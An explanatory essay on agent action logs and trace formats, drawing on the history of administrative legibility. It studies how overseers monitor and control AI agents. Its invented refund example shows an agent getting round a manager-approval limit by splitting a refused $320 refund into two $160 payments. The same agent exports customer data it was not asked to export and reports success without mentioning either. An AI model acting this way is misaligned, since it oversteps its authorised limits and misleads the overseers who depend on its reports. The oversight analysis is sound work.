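# How machine-readable records of AI agents' actions shape what overseers can see and control

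## What is a machine-readable record of an agent's actions?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps by using other software, with little supervision of each step. A company might ask one to repair a faulty program or settle a customer's complaint, and look only at the result. While the agent works, the software around it can record which programs the agent used, with what settings, when, and what they returned. These entries make up a machine-readable record of the agent's actions if they follow a fixed format that lets other programs search, sort and compare them.

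An overseer is anyone who must judge or correct an agent's actions, including a program that does so on someone's behalf. Human overseers seldom watch agents work, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that agents can take several consequential actions before a person notices the first. An overseer who doesn't watch the work has to rely on the record of it, and how well that substitutes for watching depends on the record's legibility. Legibility, a term from the study of governments, is how far an outsider without local knowledge can read, compare and act on something through standard records. Demand for such records is growing quickly. In a 2026 Deloitte survey cited in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% had a mature model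 for governing them.

### How text becomes an action

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that the model cannot edit a file, run a test or recall yesterday's session on its own. It needs the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions and memory, carries out its calls and usually writes the log. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, including the tool interface, the permission rules and the part that checks results and keeps records.

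Anthropic's *How tool use works* and Bolin's (2026) *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding agent, describe much the same process. The harness sends the model the user's instruction, a list of available tools and the request format for each tool. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a customer number and an amount. At that point nothing has happened outside the model. The harness (or a server elsewhere) determines whether to run the operation. If the operation runs, its result is added to the text that the model receives next. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model outputs a message instead of a tool call.

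Software can write an entry when the instruction arrives, when the model produces text, when the harness allows or refuses a call, when the tool returns its result, and when the closing message appears. The system the tool connects to, such as a bank's software or a database, usually keeps its own records.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that most logging systems sit inside the harness or the surrounding workflow, where they can record what the agent was doing and why it made a call. A smaller group records activity at the boundary, and few systems do both. AgentSight, for example, uses probes in the operating system and at the point where programs encrypt their traffic, so it can catch effects that the harness did not record. But an entry from the boundary may show only that some process changed a file, and someone then has to work out which agent was responsible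 and what task it was working on.

A good record also has to identify the harness, because an agent's actions depend on the harness as well as the model. On one test of mobile programming tasks, the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Gertler and colleagues use this comparison to argue that any description of an agent should name both the model and the harness. Some agents can now edit their own tools and settings during a run, so a description from the start of a session may be out of date by the end.

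### The refund session

The following example is invented. A shop discovers that it has charged nine customers twice, and it tells its agent to refund them. Under the shop's rules a manager must approve any refund above $200. The agent makes 14 tool calls:

| Call | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the customer database | Returns the nine customers |
| 2–9 | Refund eight customers, one call each | All succeed |
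| 10 | Refund $320 to the ninth customer | Refused: needs a manager's approval |
| 11–12 | Refund $160 to the ninth customer, twice | Both succeed |
| 13 | Export the customer list to a shared folder | Succeeds |
| 14 | Send an email | Succeeds |

The agent then closes with the message: "All nine customers have been refunded, and I have emailed them."

The message is accurate about the refunds, since the ninth customer did get $320 back. But no manager approved it, and the agent reached the forbidden total through two payments that were each under the limit. An overseer would want to know this even if the customer was owed the money, because the same method would work for a refund that nobody owed. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a 2026 paper on incident reporting, lists an inappropriate sequence of tool calls among the ways an agent can cause an incident, alongside faulty tools, the wrong choice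 of tool and incorrect arguments. The split refund fits the first of these categories, because calls 11 and 12 each pass inspection alone and the problem shows only when someone reads them after call 10.

The export is harder to judge. Nobody asked for it, but the agent may have needed a file of addresses to prepare the email, or it may have made a mistake. Either way, a list of customers is now stored where other staff may be able to open it, and it will stay there after the session ends.

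### What a session leaves behind

Before acting, an agent may state a plan, such as finding the double charges, refunding them and writing to the customers. Codex gives its model a tool for updating the plan, so the record includes each update as an ordinary tool call. A plan is useful mainly for comparison with what the agent did. For example, the export in call 13 stands out if the shop's agent never planned one.

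Written reasoning is the text a model produces while working out what to do. For the split refund, it could be the most revealing record, since it might include a remark that the limit applies only to single payments, or one about getting round the manager. It also requires the most caution. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use it as evidence of causes but warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action. It can also be hard to access. Bolin writes that Codex receives the reasoning from OpenAI's servers as a short summary plus an encrypted block that the server can decrypt. The user's machine can therefore store reasoning that the user cannot read.

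The action log is the list of tool calls and results that software records as they happen. The agent does not compose it, which is its great advantage over anything the agent writes about itself. The shop's log would hold all 14 entries, including the refusal, the two smaller payments and the export, though it would give no reasons for them. A transcript is fuller: it contains the whole text of the session, from the instructions through the visible reasoning, calls and results to the last message. (Engineers also speak of traces, structured records of a run that break it into timed operations.)

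The closing message is the agent's self-report. It is short and written for people, and a busy user may well read nothing else. In the Codex loop, its arrival also signals to the harness that the turn is over, without any check that the work is complete.

Last, there is the changed state of the world, such as money in nine accounts, a file in a folder or a sent email. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing them, calls this the outcome and separates it from the transcript. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends building that check into the harness, using ordinary code that inspects the real state instead of trusting the model's word. In the refund session, such a check would confirm the agent's self-report but miss the problem,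 because the ninth customer has $320 more whether or not a manager approved the refund. An overseer therefore needs the log to see how the money got there, as well as the final state to confirm that it arrived.

### Who reads the record

A user mostly wants to know whether the agent did what they asked and nothing more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that 47.7% of the software practitioners it surveyed wanted more transparency about what their agents were doing. Among the people interviewed for the study, six did not consider agents transparent and four did, and several wanted a record they could review afterwards. One survey respondent instead wanted to confine the agent to chosen folders and tools so they wouldn't have to pay constant attention.

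The operator is the organisation that runs the agent, here the shop. It needs some information before any session starts. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a company first needs an inventory of its agents, with an owner for each. Executives used summaries of ownership and risk, while builders and security staff wanted details of what each agent could access. If ten copies of the refund agent run at once, the shop also needs to know which copy made calls 11 and 12. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a lasting identifier for every running instance and a log of the full chain of actions, which the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents makes mandatory.

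An auditor or incident investigator has to work out afterwards what caused an incident. Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and information about the tools, including their state before, during and after the agent used them. In the shop's case, the investigator would need to know whether the agent's instructions mentioned the $200 rule, how the refusal at call 10 was worded, and whether somebody had changed the software the week before. How much the investigator can learn depends largely on how long the records are kept. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies, while some business customers had agreements under which the provider stored nothing by default. An investigation that starts two months after a refund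 may have only the shop's own files.

Regulators, who seldom care about one refund, need records they can compare across companies and a way to trace a harmful action to the person or firm responsible for it. A monitor, a program (often another AI model) that reads records and flags what looks wrong, needs records with consistent fields, in time to act on them. Its rules matter as much as its data. A rule that flags every request above $200 catches call 10, which the shop had already refused, but misses the split, which a monitor can catch by adding up the refunds to each customer.

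Nearly all of these readers want to know who authorised an action, but records tend to contain little about this. Wang and colleagues found that logs commonly hold inputs, outputs and timings but less often the permissions behind a call, because software can observe an operation directly, while someone must deliberately add the authority for it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts about agents, such as papers, benchmarks and engineering notes, and found a similar pattern. Monitoring or traces were clearly present in 37 of them, but evidence that an agent called a program does not show who approved the call or whether anyone checked the result.

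The readers also don't all hold the same record. Chan and colleagues explained in 2024 that the company running an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, whereas a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its tool. If the shop's harness enforces the $200 limit, the shop's payment company receives ten ordinary refund requests but no record of the refusal or the export.

### Seeing and controlling

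Much of the current discussion starts from that 2024 paper, in which Chan and colleagues proposed three kinds of measure. Agent identifiers would show a website, a bank or another agent that it is dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which agent it is and whom it acts for. Real-time monitoring would check activity as it happens and flag or block some of it. Activity logs would keep selected inputs and outputs for later investigation. The paper did not call for immediate adoption, partly because the logs of an agent that runs a person's errands also record details of that person's life, which companies or governments could abuse.

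Companies have since built parts of this, but unevenly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten offered detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, but only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that the receiving site could verify where they came from.

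Seeing what an agent did and controlling it are separate abilities. An overseer can use a log to reconstruct what happened, but needs other machinery to stop, correct or undo an action. An agent can carry on while a complete log of its actions sits on a disk, and a filter can block a harmful request without storing anything. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines an oversight layer as a monitor joined to an interface through which someone can intervene, and treats rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, as a further piece of infrastructure.

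The shop had some control at call 10, where its software refused the payment. It had none at calls 11 and 12 because nothing connected those two payments to the refusal, even though the record of them was just as good. By the time a manager reads the log, the manager can only approve the $320 after the fact or ask for it back. Deleting the exported list is also easy, provided that nobody has copied it.

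## What does history teach about making people and things legible to administrators?

The idea of legibility comes from a study of how governments supervised people and land from a distance, long before companies had AI agents to supervise. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott (1998) argued that officials could neither tax nor help a population well if only local people could describe it. Officials needed descriptions that a stranger could use, and Scott examined how they got them and what they lost in the process.

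### Names for strangers

A small road in Connecticut joins the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it takes them to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work well for locals but can confuse outsiders. Scott points out in his 2010 Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above*, that four other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. An injured driver who tells an ambulance dispatcher only "the Durham Road" hasn't given enough information. The state's maps label the road Route 77, which distinguishes it from every other road in the state but doesn't show where it goes.

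Surnames likewise made people legible to administrators. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. They didn't need one within their village, but a tax collector needed surnames to tell people apart. Scott imagines a tax collector in England facing a population in which 90% of the men share six first names. If a man offered no second name, the clerk made one up, and the man might never hear of it.

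In 1427 the Florentine state attempted an ambitious census, the *catasto*, in which householders declared their wealth, homes, land and ages. A typical man gave his own name, his father's and perhaps his grandfather's, and might add a trade or a nickname. A third of the households in Florence declared a second name of some kind, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott treats these differences as a rough gauge of how far the state's power reached. The census failed because it was expensive, many local notables wouldn't cooperate and ordinary Tuscans resisted it. Officials went back to the old tax system.

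In 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, ordered Filipinos to take surnames from an official catalogue. Each town received a few of its alphabetical pages, so in some places whole towns still have surnames beginning with the same letter. Clavería also forbade priests and officials to accept any document that used another name. But the new registers rarely included people's old names, so officials had great difficulty tracing property or tax payments to before the reform. The state, in Scott's words, had "blinded its own hindsight". A company that gave all its agents new identifiers and kept no list of the old ones would have the same difficulty connecting an agent's logs from before and after the change.

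### Maps for tax collectors

Land was harder to list than people. The standard tool was the cadastral map, which divides a territory into numbered plots and is paired with a register naming the owner who must pay the tax on each. Such maps appealed partly because they saved a journey. In 1607 John Norden, an English surveyor seeking aristocratic clients, promised that a lord "sitting in his chayre" could see what he had and who was using it.

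Landholding often didn't fit a map with one owner per plot. Scott describes an imaginary village, built from practices he had read about or encountered in Southeast Asia, where a tree belongs to the family that planted it. When the tree falls, the family keeps the trunk, the immediate neighbours get the branches, and any poorer villager may take the leaves and twigs. On large Norwegian farms, each household owned a share of the farm's value rather than a particular plot. States generally changed the ownership to suit the map. In India, the British made the people who paid the land tax full owners, and millions of cultivators lost their customary rights to the land.

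Some people let official records stop matching how they used their land. When the Russian government tried to replace scattered strips of land with compact farms, some peasants registered the new farms on paper and went on farming the strips. During the First World War, officials who had to requisition grain and animals still didn't know what a farm could spare, so they ruined some farmers while others managed to hoard.

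Scott lists five features of such official facts. They are interested, in that they cover "only those aspects of social life that are of official interest". They are nearly always documentary, meaning recorded in words or numbers. They are typically static; a map of field boundaries, for example, is correct on the day of the survey and then goes out of date. Most are aggregate, either describing a whole (the density of a road network) or combining data about individuals (an employment rate). They are also standardised, so that officials can group people and compare them on one scale.

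Scott doesn't treat legibility as harmful in itself. A network of sample hospitals allowed the US Centers for Disease Control to identify Legionnaires' disease and toxic shock syndrome, which no single doctor was well placed to notice. In 1941, under Nazi occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office used the city's very thorough population register and other sources to draw a map with one dot for every ten Jews. The occupiers used the map and lists of residents to round up the city's Jews, and eventually deported 65,000 of them. Scott notes that the same information could in principle have been used to feed them.

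### A forest planted to match its tables

Scott's best-known example is scientific forestry, which officials developed between about 1765 and 1800, largely in Prussia and Saxony. Wood was running short because felling had depleted the old forests of oak, beech and linden. Rulers who drew revenue from timber wanted to know how much they could cut each year without running out. The older method was to divide a forest into equal plots, one for each year a tree took to grow, and cut one plot a year. It gave poor forecasts because the maps were bad and the valuable trees were spread unevenly across the plots.

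Johann Gottlieb Beckmann started with a carefully surveyed sample plot. His assistants walked through it side by side, carrying boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and put the matching nail in every tree. Each man had set out with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could subtract what was left to learn how many trees of each size stood on the plot.

Mathematicians then worked out how much saleable wood a tree of each size contained. They defined a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) for each size, used the geometry of the cone to calculate its volume, and checked the results against real trees. The rest was multiplication. In modern notation, the timber in the whole forest is roughly

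V = (A / a) × (n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + n₄v₄ + n₅v₅)

where each n is the number of trees of one size on the sample plot, v is the wood in the standard tree of that size, a is the area of the plot and A is the area of the forest. The leaves that villagers fed to their cattle add nothing to this sum, and neither do birds, mushrooms or anyone's right to graze a cow. Foresters added tables of how trees of a given size and age normally grew. With those and some field tests, they could estimate what the forest held and what it would yield in later years.

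After describing the forest, the foresters replanted it to match the standard tree in their tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. Norway spruce became the usual choice. The new forest was much easier to run. Crews with little training could follow written rules, merchants got logs of even size, and foresters could test a fertiliser on nearly identical trees. Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines, but the first crop, which might take eighty years to mature, was extremely profitable.

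According to Scott, problems appeared with the second crop of spruce. The first had grown well partly because it was using up soil that the old mixed forest had built. Foresters had removed much of what renewed that soil when they cleared away dead wood and undergrowth. Pests that specialised in spruce multiplied, and storms could flatten whole stands of trees of the same age. Scott quotes a writer on German forestry who put the production loss at 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters tried to repair the damage with nesting boxes for birds that had lost their hollow trees and with ant colonies that schoolchildren looked after.

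### Did the forests really fail?

The weakest part of this story is its ending, in which spruce yields decline. According to a review of plantation forestry published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, the first serious evidence of a decline came from Germany in the 1920s, but later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. The review cites little hard evidence on yields over successive rotations, with only four major studies to draw on. When it appeared, European forests were generally growing faster than they had fifty years earlier.

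Faster growth doesn't rule out the possibility that the plantations damaged the soil. In *Changes of Tree and Stand Growth*, Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues attribute the changes in European growth to climate change and deposition (substances that reach the forest from the air) rather than to forest management. If a warmer climate and airborne nitrogen have been speeding growth, they could be hiding some soil damage. But a general collapse of second-generation spruce is hard to reconcile with the growth records.

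Scott's picture of the forests before the plantations also needs some correction. He contrasts the plantations with diverse old-growth forest, but people had exploited Central Europe's forests for pasture, mining and leaf litter for many centuries. The forest scientist Heinrich Spiecker (2024) says Norway spruce was planted in a later period of restoration, when landowners were putting trees on abandoned farmland and demand for softwood was high. Scott does mention the overcutting and that spruce was originally used as a restoration crop, but a reader can easily forget this by the end of his chapter. He also links the failing plantations to the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, which Germans mostly used in the 1980s for damage they blamed on air pollution.

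Uniform stands may be fragile even where they grow fast. *The future of the German spruce* (Timber-Online, 2025) cites national inventory figures showing that Germany's spruce stocks fell by 17% between 2012 and 2022 while its pine stocks rose. The article blames climate change, however, and the figures can't show how much uniform planting contributed. The political scientist David Laitin criticized Scott's method more broadly in a 1999 review, arguing that an author who can choose cases from every country and century will easily find some that fit.

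Foresters decided what to replant using tables that left out most of the forest. That is the useful part of the example for agent records, and it doesn't depend on how the second crop did. Each case needs its own evidence about whether a change like this ends badly.

### Why records take the shape they do

Scott explains the shape of records mainly by what rulers wanted. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter adds distrust as another pressure. Experts with secure standing can ask others to accept their judgement, as Victorian actuaries did when they told Parliament that no fixed rule could replace theirs. But experts whom powerful outsiders suspect of favouritism turn to standard numbers and published rules to show that they did not simply decide as they liked. Porter's main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which had to defend its dams and flood works against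 railways, power companies and rival agencies. Its rules for weighing costs against benefits grew stricter and more uniform as those opponents challenged its figures.

A drawback of this, in Porter's words as quoted by Scott, is a "strong incentive to prefer precise and standardizable measures to highly accurate ones". An accurate measure is of little use to a suspicious outsider if nobody can repeat it in the same way elsewhere. An auditor who distrusts the shop in the refund session will want a field that reads "approved" or "not approved" for each payment. A paragraph on what the manager knew and intended might be more accurate, but the auditor couldn't compare such paragraphs across a thousand payments.

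Records that people write for colleagues have the opposite weakness. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel and his colleagues searched the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles to learn how it chose which applicants to treat, but much of the information they needed was missing. "'Good' organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", which Garfinkel wrote with Egon Bittner and published in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), explains why. Staff had little time, and they couldn't know which details a future researcher might want. They wrote for people who already knew the patient, the author of the note and the way the clinic worked, so a hint was enough. The files served those readers reasonably well, and also met the staff's need to show, if challenged, that they had dealt with the patient properly.

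Garfinkel also watched research assistants turn the files into tidy data. To decide which box to tick, they relied on their own sense of how the clinic normally operated, which was partly what the study was supposed to find out. The same thing could happen with an agent's log. A terse error code at call 10 may be clear to the engineer who built the refund tool but not to an auditor, and a program that summarises the log for the auditor might fill the gap by assuming what usually happens in such cases.

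### What people gain from being on record

Scott's critics have mostly argued that he underestimates how much legibility helps the people being recorded. In *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the economist J. Bradford DeLong gives an example from 542, when the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were drawing away his soldiers to use on their own estates. One such landlord, Flavius Apion, had a tenant named Anoup, who lost his cattle and fell into debt. Anoup wrote to beg for mercy and called himself a slave, though he was legally free. The emperor could not see what went on between them, and the letter contains no sign that this made Anoup feel freer.

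DeLong concludes that a state can't protect people from local bullies if it can't see them, but he doesn't think seeing them is enough. A state with good records may terrorise people itself, and states with and without good records have both been poor at restraining their own officials. Apion himself had been the head of Justinian's bureaucracy. The shop's customers depend on records as Anoup did. If nobody can find out that an agent exported their details to a shared folder, nobody will remove the file. But a log helps them only if the people who hold it are willing to act.

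Donald Boudreaux, another economist in the Cato Unbound debate, emphasised that standard identifiers help strangers cooperate. A lender can use a Social Security number to check whether a borrower it has never met pays debts on time, and so the borrower gets credit. Boudreaux acknowledged that standard names also help people who want to plunder a population. Timothy Lee, a technology scholar, replied that the benefits of standards do not require compulsion. Millions of organisations adopted the internet's addressing system because it was useful to them, and in Lee's view it made people easy to find only if they wanted to be found.

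Scott conceded much of this. He agreed that standardisation can bring large gains in wealth and freedom. His example was France, where citizens with equal rights replaced the unequal estates of the old regime, but Napoleon could also conscript them. Scott thought coercion was usually a matter of degree. He also insisted that large companies simplify as ruthlessly as states, though a company's simplifications have to be profitable. This is relevant to agents' logs because most of the organisations that decide what the logs contain are companies.

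Other critics question whether the records caused the disasters. Scott blamed the failure of Soviet collective farming partly on planners who overrode what farmers knew about their land. The political theorist Russell Hardin, reviewing the book in 2001, answered that collectivisation failed because of its incentives. Even a farmer who knows the soil perfectly may not work hard for a harvest that others will take. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* blames authoritarian power, and compares legibility to overgrown brush in a wildfire started by an arsonist.

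Hardin's objection is a useful warning against relying on better logs to fix agents. Suppose the refund agent split the payment because its developers had rewarded it for closing complaints quickly. A more detailed log would help the shop find the split, but the agent would still have a reason to split payments again.

### Three predictions for agent records

Taken together, this history suggests three things to expect of the records that AI agents leave:

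1. They will show what their designers needed.
2. People will act on the record in place of the thing it describes.
3. The thing will change to fit the record.

Beckmann's nails came in five colours because his employers sold timber by size, and the clinic's files suited the staff who treated patients. If agent logs likewise suit their users' work, those that engineers design for finding faults should contain plenty of error codes and timings but little about who approved an action and why. Wang and colleagues' finding that logs often omit permissions fits this prediction, although one pattern in one review is modest support. A debugging log that also let an outsider establish who had authorised each payment would be evidence against it.

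The prediction that people will act on the record comes from cases such as Clavería's decree, which voided any petition a man made in his everyday name. Scott notes that an error in an official document can have more power, and for longer, than an unreported truth. In the shop, a clerk who sees refunds recorded as successful for all nine customers will probably close the complaint. If the company's inventory lists the agent as "read-only", security staff may skip it in their checks even though it can move money. The prediction would be wrong if overseers routinely checked the record against the actual accounts and folders.

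People or things can come to fit a record in two ways. Those in charge can change them, as foresters did when they replanted forests to fit the yield tables. People can also change their own behavior, as French householders did when they built with fewer windows to reduce a tax on windows. Both could happen with agents. A company might restrict its agents to tools that produce tidy entries, and a model whose training rewards good-looking records might learn to produce them.

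Such changes can be improvements. If the shop switched to a refund tool that required a manager's approval code whenever a customer's total passed $200, it would be reshaping the work to suit the record, and splitting a refund would become harder. The prediction is therefore only that behaviour will change once someone scores the records. Evidence against it would be agents acting the same way whether or not their records were scored.

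### Where the analogy may fail

Much of what Scott describes follows from the cost of collecting facts. Beckmann counted a sample plot because nobody could afford to put a nail in every tree, and expense was one reason the Florentine census failed. A harness can record every tool call at little cost. The calls are already standardised, so a log can contain an exact copy of the request for $160, whereas a map can only represent a field. An action log is still interested, documentary and standardised in Scott's sense, but it needn't be static or aggregate. But only what passes through the harness is cheap to record, and that may not include what the customer actually owes or what the manager intended.

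Officials wanted averages and categories largely because no one in the capital could absorb the customs of every village. But a language model can read a long transcript in ordinary prose and answer questions about it, so overseers may have less need to force everything into a few fields. This weakens the case for expecting narrow records. Garfinkel's difficulty remains, because a reader who lacks the context will miss the meaning of a hint however fast it reads.

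In Schneier on Security's *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier argue that people now delegate to software both the writing and the reading of simplified descriptions. The result may be legible to another program but not to the person in charge, whereas the Prussian forester could read his own tables.

The most serious difference may be that an agent writes part of its own record. People in Scott's cases sometimes supplied the facts too, as Tuscan householders did when they declared their property, and local officials in many countries understated their population and harvests to keep taxes down. But an agent can write much more, including its plan, its visible reasoning and its closing report, and its prose is equally fluent whether or not what it writes is accurate. The agent's words also appear in the action log, since it fills in the arguments of each call.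 If the shop's refund tool had a box for the reason, the log would record whatever the agent typed there for calls 11 and 12, perhaps "duplicate charge, part one" and "duplicate charge, part two".

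## What do current trace formats capture, and what do they leave out?

A log can hold an exact copy of every request an agent makes, but a standard format may leave out the amounts and names in those requests unless somebody chooses to record them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared formats for monitoring software, leaves them out by default in its conventions for generative AI. Many companies will encounter these conventions through products they already use. Groves (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that Datadog, Grafana and other monitoring firms build their displays around them.

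### Traces and spans

A trace is the structured record of a run. It consists of spans, each of which records one operation. A span has a name, start and end times, its own identifier and its trace's identifier. It also has fields, each of which pairs a standard name with a value, such as `gen_ai.tool.name` with `issue_refund`.

Most spans also contain the identifier of a parent span, the operation that started them. In the refund session, the top span would cover the agent's whole run, with a child span for each request to the model and each of the 14 tool calls. If the refund tool contacted the payment company, that request could have its own span one level further down. Monitoring software displays the spans as a tree with a time bar for each one, so an engineer can quickly find which database query caused a delay.

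The tree records the order of events and which operation started which, but not the reason for any of them. Calls 10, 11 and 12 would be siblings under the same parent, and the only link between the refusal and the two small payments would be that the payments came straight after it.

Engineers developed tracing for ordinary programs spread across many machines. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, notes that tracing had standard spans for web requests and database queries but none for running an agent.

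### Which fields come as standard

OpenTelemetry fills that gap with a list of named operations. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `create_agent` for setting up an agent and `invoke_agent` for running it. A companion document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers model calls (`chat`, for example), searches of a document store (`retrieval`) and tool calls (`execute_tool`).

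Each field has one of four requirement levels. Software must always fill in a required field, and must fill in a conditionally required field when a stated condition holds. For example, `error.type` is required if the operation ended in an error. Software should normally fill in a recommended field if it has the value, and should leave out an opt-in field unless the operator asks for it.

Only two fields are always required for a call to a model, the name of the operation and the provider. Fifteen more are recommended. These include seven request settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and four token counts. Tokens are the pieces of text by which providers usually charge. The opt-in fields are the system's instructions, the messages sent to the model, the messages it returned and the definitions of its tools.

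The only required field in the record of a tool call is the operation name. The tool's name, type and description are recommended, as is an identifier for the call. The arguments and result are opt-in. The record of a successful call normally differs from that of a failed one only in having no error. No standard field records who approved the call.

This somewhat supports the prediction that records show what their designers needed. Engineers who monitor cost and speed get token counts and timings by default, while an auditor gets nothing about authority. Privacy could also explain the missing amounts, since OpenTelemetry warns that messages and arguments may contain sensitive information. But privacy doesn't explain the missing approval field well, because an approval code needn't identify any customer.

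The conventions are still changing. In June 2026, version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's general conventions moved everything on generative AI to a separate repository, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice at the old address, confirms this and warns that the project no longer maintains the page. The field levels above are the ones OpenTelemetry published before the move. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the new repository has added operations for planning, workflows and memory. The repository still had the status "Development" and had no official release by 21 August.

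An unfinished standard makes old records harder to search. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording tools that follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old fields unless an operator sets an option to switch. Two agents in the same organization may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss records that use the other.

### The two $160 refunds as spans

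By default, the spans for calls 11 and 12 might look like this (the identifiers and times are invented):

| Field | Call 11 | Call 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Span name | `execute_tool issue_refund` | `execute_tool issue_refund` |
| Trace identifier | `7f3a` | `7f3a` |
| Span identifier | `b11` | `b12` |
| Parent span identifier | `a01` | `a01` |
| Start time | 10:04:31 | 10:04:34 |
| Duration | 0.41 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
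| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `issue_refund` | `issue_refund` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_11` | `call_12` |
| `error.type` | absent | absent |

Across the whole session, an overseer would find ten refund spans without an error and one with an error. An overseer who knew that the shop owed refunds to nine customers would see one success too many and have good reason to look further. But the overseer would have to get that number from another source, such as the original complaint, because the trace would contain it only in the agent's instructions, its messages and the result of call 1, all of which are opt-in. The overseer also couldn't tell whether the agent had paid somebody twice by accident or split one payment in two.

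Even the count of ten depends on how the refund tool reports a refusal. If call 10 ends in an error, the harness must set `error.type`, perhaps to `approval_required`. If the tool returns an ordinary message that a manager must approve the payment, the harness may treat the call as a success, and the overseer would count 11 refunds. A harness that blocks the request before the tool runs might not write a tool span.

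With content switched on, each span gains two fields:

| Field | Call 11 | Call 12 |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `{"customer": "C-309", "amount": 160}` | `{"customer": "C-309", "amount": 160}` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | `{"status": "paid", "refund": "R-871"}` | `{"status": "paid", "refund": "R-872"}` |

Now the overseer, or a simple program, can add up the payments to customer C-309 and find that they exceed $200. Call 10 would contain a request for $320 to the same customer, so the order of events would reveal the method. The arguments of call 13 would probably also name the shared folder. The overseer still couldn't see whether a manager had approved anything. To find out whether the agent's instructions mentioned the $200 rule, the overseer would need another opt-in field, the one for system instructions.

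The message fields are much bulkier than the tool fields, because the harness sends the model the history of the session at every step. If the refund agent made its calls one at a time, the model would run 15 times, and the customer list from call 1 would be part of the input on 14 of those occasions. Suppose that every step adds about the same amount of text, s. Recording the full input at each of n steps then takes up

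s × (1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1)/2

which is (n + 1)/2 times as much as keeping each piece of text once. That is 8 times as much for the refund session and about 150 times as much for a session of 300 steps. An operator who mainly wants amounts and recipients would do better to record the tool arguments and leave the message histories off, if the software allows the choice.

### The same fields with different meanings

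Wang and colleagues offer a broader way to judge what a logging system captures. Their survey of 90 studies includes a comparison of 16 logging approaches on ten yes-or-no criteria:

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Where does it record? | Whole runs; single calls to models or tools; communication between agents or components |
| What does it record? | The agents' identities and changing state; inputs and results; measurements such as time and cost; visible reasoning; permissions |
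| How does it record? | Code inside the agent's software; interception at an outer boundary |

By these criteria, a default OpenTelemetry span records a single call and some measurements. It would not count as recording inputs and results, because Wang and colleagues require more than identifiers, times and status.

Like permissions, reasoning is often missing from the surveyed logs. The survey's discussion names two approaches that keep reasoning and three that keep some information about permissions. These are mostly research systems, because the survey excluded industrial documentation that lacked technical and empirical detail. A company that runs its monitoring with default settings may well record less than the survey's typical log, which includes inputs and results.

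The survey also warns that records with the same structure can have different meanings. Programs that combine logs from several sources sort the entries into shared types, but someone has to write the sorting rules for each source. Suppose one shop's `issue_refund` tool returns a success when the money leaves the account, and another's when the request joins a queue. Both produce the same span, so an auditor who adds them together will count refunds that may never be paid. A language model would do no better, because nothing in the spans distinguishes a queued refund from a paid one.

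OpenTelemetry requires a provider field but acknowledges that it reflects the recording software's best knowledge and may not name the company whose model was used. Many companies offer their models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so a span marked `openai` might describe a call to another company's model. Groves adds that some tools advertised as following the conventions use the right names with the wrong data types or structure.

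One remedy is to keep each original entry beside its converted version. FOAP, a system in the survey, does this when a language model converts incoming events to a common format. In prototype tests, the conversion succeeded less often as the events became more varied, so the originals are worth keeping.

### Inside the harness or at the boundary

Logging systems usually sit inside the harness and record only the calls they wrap. If the shop had given its agent a general tool for running commands instead of a refund tool, the agent could have written a short script that issued ten refunds. The harness would have recorded a single successful call to the command tool.

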